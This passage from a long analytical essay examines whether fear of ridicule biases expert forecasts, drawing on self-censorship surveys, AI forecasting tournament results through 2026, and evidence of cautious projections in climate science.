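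No one seems to have studied AI researchers' views on extinction risk with a list experiment or by randomly assigning them to give named or anonymous answers. Either method would be easy to add to an existing survey.

### What other fields have found

The most direct way to study self-censorship is to ask people about it, as Cory Clark and colleagues (2024) did in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. They interviewed 41 professors to identify ten conclusions that the profession treats as taboo, most of them about differences between groups of people, and then surveyed 470 professors. For each conclusion, some were 100% certain it was true and others were 100% certain it was false. Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship, so anyone who judged the field by what its members said aloud would have overestimated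 the consensus against those conclusions.

Tenured psychology professors reported as much self-censorship and fear of the consequences as untenured ones. This weakens the assumption that stigma around AI risk mainly silences people with insecure careers. If the same pattern holds in computer science, a tenured professor's silence about AI risk does not prove sincere disbelief in it. However, the psychologists were describing their own reluctance, and people may exaggerate how much courage they would need to say what they think.

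In *The Chilling Effect*, Joanna Kempner (2008) studied how scientists responded to a political attack on their research. In 2003 American politicians and activists had criticised grants from the National Institutes of Health, many of them for research on sex or drug use, as a waste of money. The agency defended every grant and withdrew none. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82. She reports that about half now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. Around a tenth said the controversy had made them more determined to continue.

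Kempner had no comparison group of scientists whose grants had escaped criticism, and the pressure she studied came from politicians rather than colleagues. But she asked about particular actions, which are easier to remember accurately than a general feeling of caution. An AI survey could ask whether people had ever removed "AGI" or "extinction" from a paper or a grant application, and who they had been worried about.

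Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell (2023) surveyed academics about unidentified aerial phenomena, an older official term for UFOs, and asked what would change their minds about studying this disreputable subject. They received answers from 1,460 people at 144 American universities, about 4% of those invited. *Faculty perceptions of unidentified aerial phenomena* reports that 19% said they or someone they knew had seen such a phenomenon. Only about 4% had done related research, but more than a third had some interest in doing so.

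When respondents were asked what would make them more likely to start such research, 43% chose a reputable scholar in their discipline doing it, and 55% chose funding. Kuran's account of tipping points would predict the first answer, since a respected colleague's involvement lowers the risk to the reputations of others who join. A survey limited to stigma would have missed the more common answer, funding.

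## Forecasting records: whether stigma explains the errors

Surveys can show what researchers sincerely believe, but not whether those beliefs are accurate. If fear of ridicule made forecasts worse, people should have underestimated AI progress, and they should have forecast more accurately when their forecasts were private and they were paid for accuracy. Forecasting tournaments come close to those conditions. Nearly all the scored forecasts of AI date from 2018 or later, so they provide little evidence about earlier decades, when talk of AGI was less respectable.

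### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts online with others of their own type, and finally saw the forecasts and arguments of the other groups. They could revise their answers throughout, and typically spent dozens of hours on them. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also paid people for correctly predicting their peers' forecasts. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential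 Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they rewarded persuasive arguments too.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
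| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and about 0.58 for the experts. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

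These results are less damning than they look, because all four depended largely on how fast the same kind of AI improved. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would look badly wrong on all four if that one unlikely event happened. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

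The same people expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. General caution about technology therefore cannot explain why they underestimated AI.

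Forecasters had also underestimated progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays accurate forecasters. They expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by June 2022, and it reached 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that over the contests of 2021 to 2023 Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were better calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports that forecasters underestimated progress, but says that AI experts underestimated it even more.

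Forecasters have done better on other sets of AI questions. Metaculus ran a tournament from December 2018 to December 2019 with 100 questions meant to be useful to policymakers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 for the community on the questions that had resolved by then. Many had not yet resolved, and questions that resolve early may be easier than the rest.

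### The expert panel begun in 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey that allows a more recent test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants' pay depends partly on proper scoring rules, under which they can expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe.

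In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

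However, the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had each solved just one beforehand, but had solved three between them. Compared with that combined total, GPT-5.2 had added two problems. That makes the jump smaller, but the forecast still looks too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

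Mathematics produced larger surprises. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. Todd gives the best score as 94% in September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

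On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted every step. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

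The median expert therefore thought the correct outcome more likely than not, with a Brier score of 0.16 on the 2040 question. But because the question covered fifteen years, this score doesn't show how badly people misjudged the timing. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and joined the panel in August 2025, had given only a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median date of December 2035, although their question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and have its proof published in a journal. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

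The group that expects more AI progress has also changed since 2022. In the panel's first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which superforecasters expected more progress than experts on two prominent questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
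|---|---|---|
| When most panel members will agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| When AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2028 | 2030 |

The gap on AGI is small compared with the median expert's own uncertainty, since the range for the middle half of the possibilities ran from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters had also changed their minds more, which is more telling. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology transforms society, their average forecast for AI in 2040 had risen by 0.39 points in nine months, against 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. AI was still advancing faster than superforecasters and experts expected. They forecast that it would manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

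### Forecasts that were too fast

Most errors in the recent tournaments were underestimates, but many earlier AI forecasts were overestimates. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. More than a third of the forecasters had placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and then-current predictions were similar to ones that had already failed. Striking dates are more likely to end up in such a collection, but the review still shows that many people were willing to make bold forecasts and that these were often wrong.

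Prominent people in AI have continued to overestimate how soon it would advance. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The misses included Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their loudness cannot represent the field, but they show that not every error about AI is an underestimate. Todd thought company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that adding up to a year to their dates would have worked well.

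The most detailed test of an aggressive forecast comes from its own writers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a development that the scenario expected in ten months would take about fifteen months.

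Progress fell short of the scenario on some measures but not others. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also rose more slowly than predicted, while its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly beat the forecast of $18 billion. The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. It gives each category equal weight, and when Lifland and Kokotajlo counted each prediction equally, the average pace was 75%. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the main estimate to about 75%.

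By November the forecasters thought they had underestimated something more important, how much AI was speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%. METR's estimate is a judgement with a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so it is weaker evidence than an exam score. But within two years the same people had evidently overestimated some kinds of progress and underestimated another.

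An earlier forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, failed in a different way. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades eight of its main predictions against evidence from mid-2026, and finds three on track, four still undecided and one clearly wrong. The essay seems to have judged the speed of progress fairly well, but it wrongly predicted that openly released models would fade, and so misjudged who would make that progress.

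### What forecasters got right in 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's survey predictions for 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and found most of the respondents through its social media posts and newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as extinction, so few of them can have thought it shameful to expect rapid progress.

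| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
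| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, somewhat high on one and too low on the other two. Forecasters did worse on events outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern by a factor of about three. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

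This group did far better on FrontierMath than most of the expert panel. It predicted 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd, whose forecasts were higher than most on the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026. The group may have done better because its members didn't face ridicule for expecting rapid progress. They may also have followed AI more closely than the economists and policy researchers on the panel, or happened to be optimists in a year when optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

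### Why reputation cannot be the only cause

Participants in the 2022 tournament who expected rapid progress had little reason to hide it, because the organisers published results for groups and promised prizes for accuracy. Superforecasters also had no standing in AI to protect, yet they gave the actual results less than half the probability that the AI experts did. If fear of colleagues' ridicule had shaped the forecasts, the experts should have given the lower probabilities, because they had more to lose by sounding excited about AI.

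The 2025 expert panel also suggests that stigma does not explain the errors. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant. If a taboo in academic computer science had been holding forecasts down, computer scientists should have predicted noticeably less progress than people at AI companies, where predictions of rapid progress are common.

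People who had already accepted the stigma of a bold forecast made the same mistake. In March 2025 Todd argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He later found that most of his clearest errors had been underestimates. *AI 2027* made one of the most startling predictions in the field under its authors' names, yet still gave the acceleration of 2026 almost no chance.

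Forecasters in both tournaments still had some audience. In 2022 teammates could see one another's forecasts and arguments, and someone might have avoided a number that would look silly to them. The organisers could test for this by comparing the forecasts people made alone with those they made after discussion, although people also revise because they learn something. Paying participants to predict one another's answers need not encourage conformity, since a person can forecast 30% and correctly guess that others will say 5%. Such payments are more of a problem when the panel's own opinion determines the correct answer, as in the forecast of when most members will agree that AGI exists. A member who thinks AGI will arrive in 2030 but that colleagues will take ten years to admit it should answer 2040.

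At least one correct forecast was ridiculed. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who, in July 2025, foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". This may have discouraged others from saying the same, but Marcus was criticizing the claim rather than Schmidt himself, and Schmidt had made his prediction openly.

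### Trends, base rates and badly written questions

A more ordinary explanation is that forecasters misread trends. In explaining his own errors, Todd said he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also said he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

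The second mistake can produce large errors. Suppose that the odds of a model solving a typical problem on some test double every three months. A score of 2% becomes 3.9%, then 7.5%. Someone who sees these three scores and keeps adding the latest gain of 3.6 points every three months would predict about 26% fifteen months later. Five more doublings of the odds would bring the score to 72%, so the forecast would be 46 points too low even if the forecaster had no fear of anyone's opinion.

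Epoch AI found signs of the same problem in forecasters' explanations for their answers on Cybench. Some had said that the test seemed hard instead of extending the trend in its recent scores. Extending trends also led to errors. Many people predicted AI companies' revenue by assuming that it would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected scores to keep rising rapidly, but they rose less than predicted.

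Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extrapolate from trends had long expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In 2025 the professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not yet compete. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true then, but he now considers them close to human performance. He had doubted that language models were the right tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights, a technical reason that turned out to be wrong.

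Base rates can also lead people to underestimate change. Superforecasters often start by asking how frequently something has happened before. By mid-2025, mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize Problem in the 25 years since the list appeared. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 10% by the end of 2027 and about 46% by the end of 2040. Sensible people on the panel gave similar figures. The method fails when something new, such as an AI that can do research mathematics, changes the rate.

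Bad questions can distort forecasts in either direction. One question on the expert panel offered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slowest, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) complained that calling this slow would lead people to expect too much. A member of the Institute's team replied that participants only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

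Bouchard also noticed that the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, while the report presented the answers as probabilities. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who thinks that result is barely more likely than not should both answer 30%. The Institute corrected its wording. Even a careful team can misdescribe a forecast, but this mistake cannot explain the errors about the Mathematical Olympiad or MMLU, where the questions had clear answers.

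The choice of questions also affects forecasting errors. Organisers tend to pick tests on which AI still does badly, since nobody needs a forecast for a test that AI has nearly mastered. The best score on a fixed test cannot fall, and any one of dozens of models can raise it, so a forecaster who pictures a typical new model will guess too low.

### A consensus formed earlier

Stigma could still have distorted the forecasts by affecting what researchers published before the tournaments began. The superforecasters in 2022 were not machine learning researchers and had to rely partly on the field's published work. If researchers had spent years avoiding bold predictions, a superforecaster might have absorbed their caution and sincerely repeated it in private, even with a prize at stake. This resembles Price's reputation trap, in which people sincerely hold a belief based on thin evidence.

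Superforecasters' large revisions since 2025 fit this account, because outsiders with borrowed opinions would have more to change once the results were clear. But the revisions fit a simpler account equally well, since there was a great deal of new evidence and superforecasters earned their title partly by responding quickly to such evidence.

The caution may also have had causes other than stigma. Decades of failed predictions had given AI researchers reason to distrust early dates. Forecasters in 2025 also heard no single consensus. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the panel rejected those dates. The panel had reason to discount predictions from people who were raising money, but probably discounted them too much. Commercial incentives may thus have led other people to forecast slower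 progress by making the fastest forecasts less believable.

The tournaments can separate some of these causes. They are strong evidence against the idea that people hid accurate forecasts, and the written explanations support the view that some errors came from misreading trends. They cannot show whether forecasters adopted an inherited consensus or used base rates sensibly, because both lead a sincere person to a low number. An organiser could test this by giving some forecasters only past test scores and others only a summary of expert opinion, then seeing which group did worse. Repeating the experiment for a technology whose enthusiasts nobody mocks would also help. Hopes for green hydrogen were excessive in 2022, when optimism about clean energy was respectable, which may suggest that stigma matters. But factories and pipelines take longer to build than software, and that alone might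 explain the difference.

### Patel and Erdil

By late 2026, well-known people were openly defending very different dates for advanced AI. Earlier that year Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists Patel's change among several revisions that month, along with Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

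Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, has a slower forecast. Epoch AI says he has publicly argued that AGI was several decades away. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. His business would probably benefit if investors expected automation sooner, so a commercial motive is a poor explanation for his caution.

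Erdil disagrees with faster forecasters partly about what tests measure. Epoch AI contrasts him with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks the scores are weak evidence that AI can do a whole job. Better results on FrontierMath should therefore change Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's. Like Pinker and Alexander, Erdil and Lifland are too well known to show what a junior researcher would risk. But Patel changed his mind in public and gave evidence for it, as we would expect if stigma is weak.

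### Catastrophe has no score

All the scored forecasts above are about what AI can do or how people use it, not whether it will cause extinction. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the median superforecaster in 2022 put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters had also underestimated AI's progress by more than experts had, but that doesn't show that they underestimated the danger.

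The tournament gives little support for this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence either way, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and participants differed too little in accuracy for a modest link to show up clearly. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, but accuracy on that question would not show skill at predicting how AGI would affect people.

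A small study suggests that the two kinds of forecast do diverge. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their estimates were close, at 20.5% and 18%.

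The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to assume that progress had accelerated threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent that transformation. The exact figures mean little because there were only 18 participants, some of whose estimates differed by factors of thousands, but evidence about AI's abilities was clearly not enough to make the groups agree about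 danger.

Some forecasting questions fall between what a model can do and what harm results. The 421 forecasters whom Epoch AI studied also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models during 2025. Their median probability was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. Their median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but that rating rose as well. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. The group was unusually worried about AI yet underestimated a dangerous capability, so alarm about the distant future had not made its members expect the worst of the coming year. The rating measures what a model could help someone do. How often anyone will do it depends on people, laws and luck, and the forecasters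 have not yet been scored on that question.

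## Climate science: whether caution biased published projections

Climate science allows a better test than AI of whether fear of seeming alarmist lowers a field's forecasts. Its researchers have published numerical projections since 1970, and many of the years those projections covered have now passed. People who doubt global warming say that climate scientists exaggerate to win attention and grants, while some climate scientists say that their colleagues' caution hides the danger.

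### Hansen on scientific reticence

Carmakers suing California's air regulator once questioned James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, about his statement that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. Their lawyer challenged him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. He could not immediately think of one, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with the relevant scientists. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) attributed the difference between their private concern and public statements to "scientific reticence", a reluctance to state alarming conclusions in public.

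In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who played down the danger did better at winning research money. He also recalled that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own group after he published a paper on global warming in 1981, and that it singled out the paper for criticism. When Shane Legg recalls eye-rolling, he describes no penalty as concrete as the loss of funding.

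Some of Hansen's evidence dates from the late 1980s, when participants at a conference told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is close to an admission of self-censorship, but a scientist can think a claim is probably true and still sincerely believe that the evidence is too weak to present to Congress.

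Hansen admitted that he could not prove reticence existed. His own forecast assumed that melting ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades that comes to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres, or about 5 metres. At that rate of doubling, the ice sheets would have added about 2 millimetres a year from 2015 to 2025. A 2023 compilation of satellite data led by Inès Otosaka found that they added about 1 millimetre a year from 2016 to 2020. A few years of data cannot refute a forecast for a century, but colleagues who did not predict as much sea level rise as Hansen may simply have thought he was wrong.

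### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) turned Hansen's complaint into a testable hypothesis in *Climate change prediction*. They argued that scientists are more afraid of predicting too much than of predicting too little, and called the resulting bias "erring on the side of least drama". This bias differs from reputational herding, which would pull both unusually high and unusually low estimates towards the consensus.

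To test for this bias, they gathered earlier comparisons of outcomes with projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

| Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sea level, 1990 report | Rose less than projected |
| Temperature, 1990 report | Rose less than projected |
| Sea level, 2001 report: under 2 mm a year | Rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
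| Temperature, 2001 report | Rose 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the projected range |
| Arctic summer sea ice, 2007 report | Shrank faster than in any of the models |

Brysse and colleagues also pointed out that no IPCC projection had included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. They found that the IPCC's claims about hurricanes were close to those of a later expert review.

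The errors in projections after 1990 are mostly underestimates, but this pattern rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to. Several of the reviews used overlapping data, and faster melting of the ice sheets explains part of the error in sea level projections. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that even if scientists were not averse to dramatic findings, their predictions might lag behind a climate that responds in sudden jumps.

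Brysse and colleagues proposed that scientists' caution comes mainly from their own values of objectivity, restraint and dispassion. A dramatic result provokes emotion, which feels inappropriate to most scientists, so they demand more evidence for it than for a dull one. The usual 95% statistical threshold has a similar effect because it guards more strictly against false alarms than against missed effects. Political attacks also encourage caution, but Brysse and colleagues thought that American politics could not explain a pattern in reports by scientists from all over the world. They also found similar resistance to dramatic explanations in geology, where no industry had a stake.

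If they are right, much of the bias is sincere, so an anonymous survey would miss it. Researchers who doubted that AI was dangerous could have had the same bias without fearing ridicule.

Their interviews also give some evidence of fear. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than those in recent IPCC reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of the reports, thought that industry attacks on the climate scientist Ben Santer after 1995 had made later authors more cautious.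 Shanklin's remark describes self-censorship directly, but it is one person's impression, and nobody had recorded the private guesses.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet in the 2007 report

The team's most detailed case concerns a number that the IPCC left out of its 2007 report. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, sea level would rise by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. In the years before the report, satellite and field observations showed parts of the sheet changing much faster than computer models had indicated. The IPCC therefore had to project sea level without a model it trusted.

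Brysse and colleagues describe four options for the IPCC authors. They could have used the unreliable models with a warning, presented several rough estimates from other methods, or published a total and called it a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to calculate what they could, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers, and add a small allowance for the ice sheets. The allowance assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing into the sea much as they had recently. This gave a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, and the authors noted that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow.

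Several authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. The rough estimates were new and had not yet passed peer review, and Richard Alley, a lead author, said that "we don't know enough to give an answer". These are good reasons for not inventing a figure, but weaker ones for publishing a range that looked complete. Hansen noted that many news reports said the IPCC had reduced its forecast, and that commentators then used this against people who expected a rise of metres. The IPCC could have admitted the same ignorance, without reassuring anyone, by describing the range as a lower bound.

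Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Brysse and colleagues suspected that groups seeking consensus avoid dramatic conclusions more than individuals do, but they conceded that it was too early to tell whether the published range was too low.

### Neglected extremes

Caution could also affect which futures scientists study. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted every mention of a temperature in degrees Celsius in IPCC reports published from 2013 to 2019. It compared the counts with one published estimate of how likely each level of warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, as it does by 2100 in many scenarios without strong climate policy. Warming of 3°C or more had about a two-thirds chance but received just over 10% of the mentions, and warming of 6°C or more had a 10% chance but received less than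 1%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed concentration. At about 450 parts per million, the mentions roughly match the probabilities. The search also picked up temperatures unrelated to future global warming, such as the preferred temperature of salmon. These errors were most common at high temperatures, so the reports discuss extreme warming even less than the counts suggest.

Jehn and colleagues listed "least drama" as a possible cause but thought the more obvious explanation was that researchers were answering policymakers' questions. Governments adopted a 2°C target in 2010, and in 2015 they added the hope of stopping at 1.5°C and asked the IPCC for a special report on it. A follow-up study by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), supports this explanation. It found that the first four IPCC assessments, published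 from 1990 to 2007, gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The shift to lower temperatures began with the fifth, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were above 2°C. If fear of attacks like industry's on Santer in the 1990s had caused the shift, it should have begun much earlier.

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called for research on whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They argued that managing risk requires knowing the worst plausible cases, and that warming could make other disasters, such as war or famine, more likely or harder to recover from. They blamed the neglect of this research on international climate targets, the culture of least drama and the difficulty of studying risks that spread between systems.

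In their published reply *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that scientists neglect them. By their count, the highest-emission scenarios make up about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on the impacts of climate change, although many experts now consider these scenarios implausible. They feared that more research on extremes would crowd out research on more likely futures, and noted that mistaken predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s had contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion.

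Both counts can be accurate. A study may use a very high emissions scenario while the report that cites it often mentions 1.5°C because that is the governments' goal. A reader of the follow-up by Jehn and colleagues proposed checking how many mentions of low temperatures appear next to phrases such as "Paris Agreement", which would help separate discussion of targets from research on effects.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied in *Reply to Burgess et al.* (2022) that studying a high-emission scenario is not the same as studying catastrophe, because moderate warming could also end in disaster if societies were fragile or responded badly. They imagined five links, from emissions to human responses, each with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe at one or more links is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Because the 99% is an assumption, the calculation illustrates how small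 risks accumulate and does not estimate the actual risk.

### How accurate temperature projections were

The most systematic check on climate projections found no general bias. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published from 1970 to 2001, with later measurements.

A projection can fail because the model misrepresents the climate or because its users guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate these errors, the team also calculated how much each model warmed for a given forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences:

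implied warming from doubled CO₂ = F × ΔT / ΔF.

F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide (3.7 watts per square metre), ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity.

| Test | Consistent with observations | Too much warming | Too little warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming for a given forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

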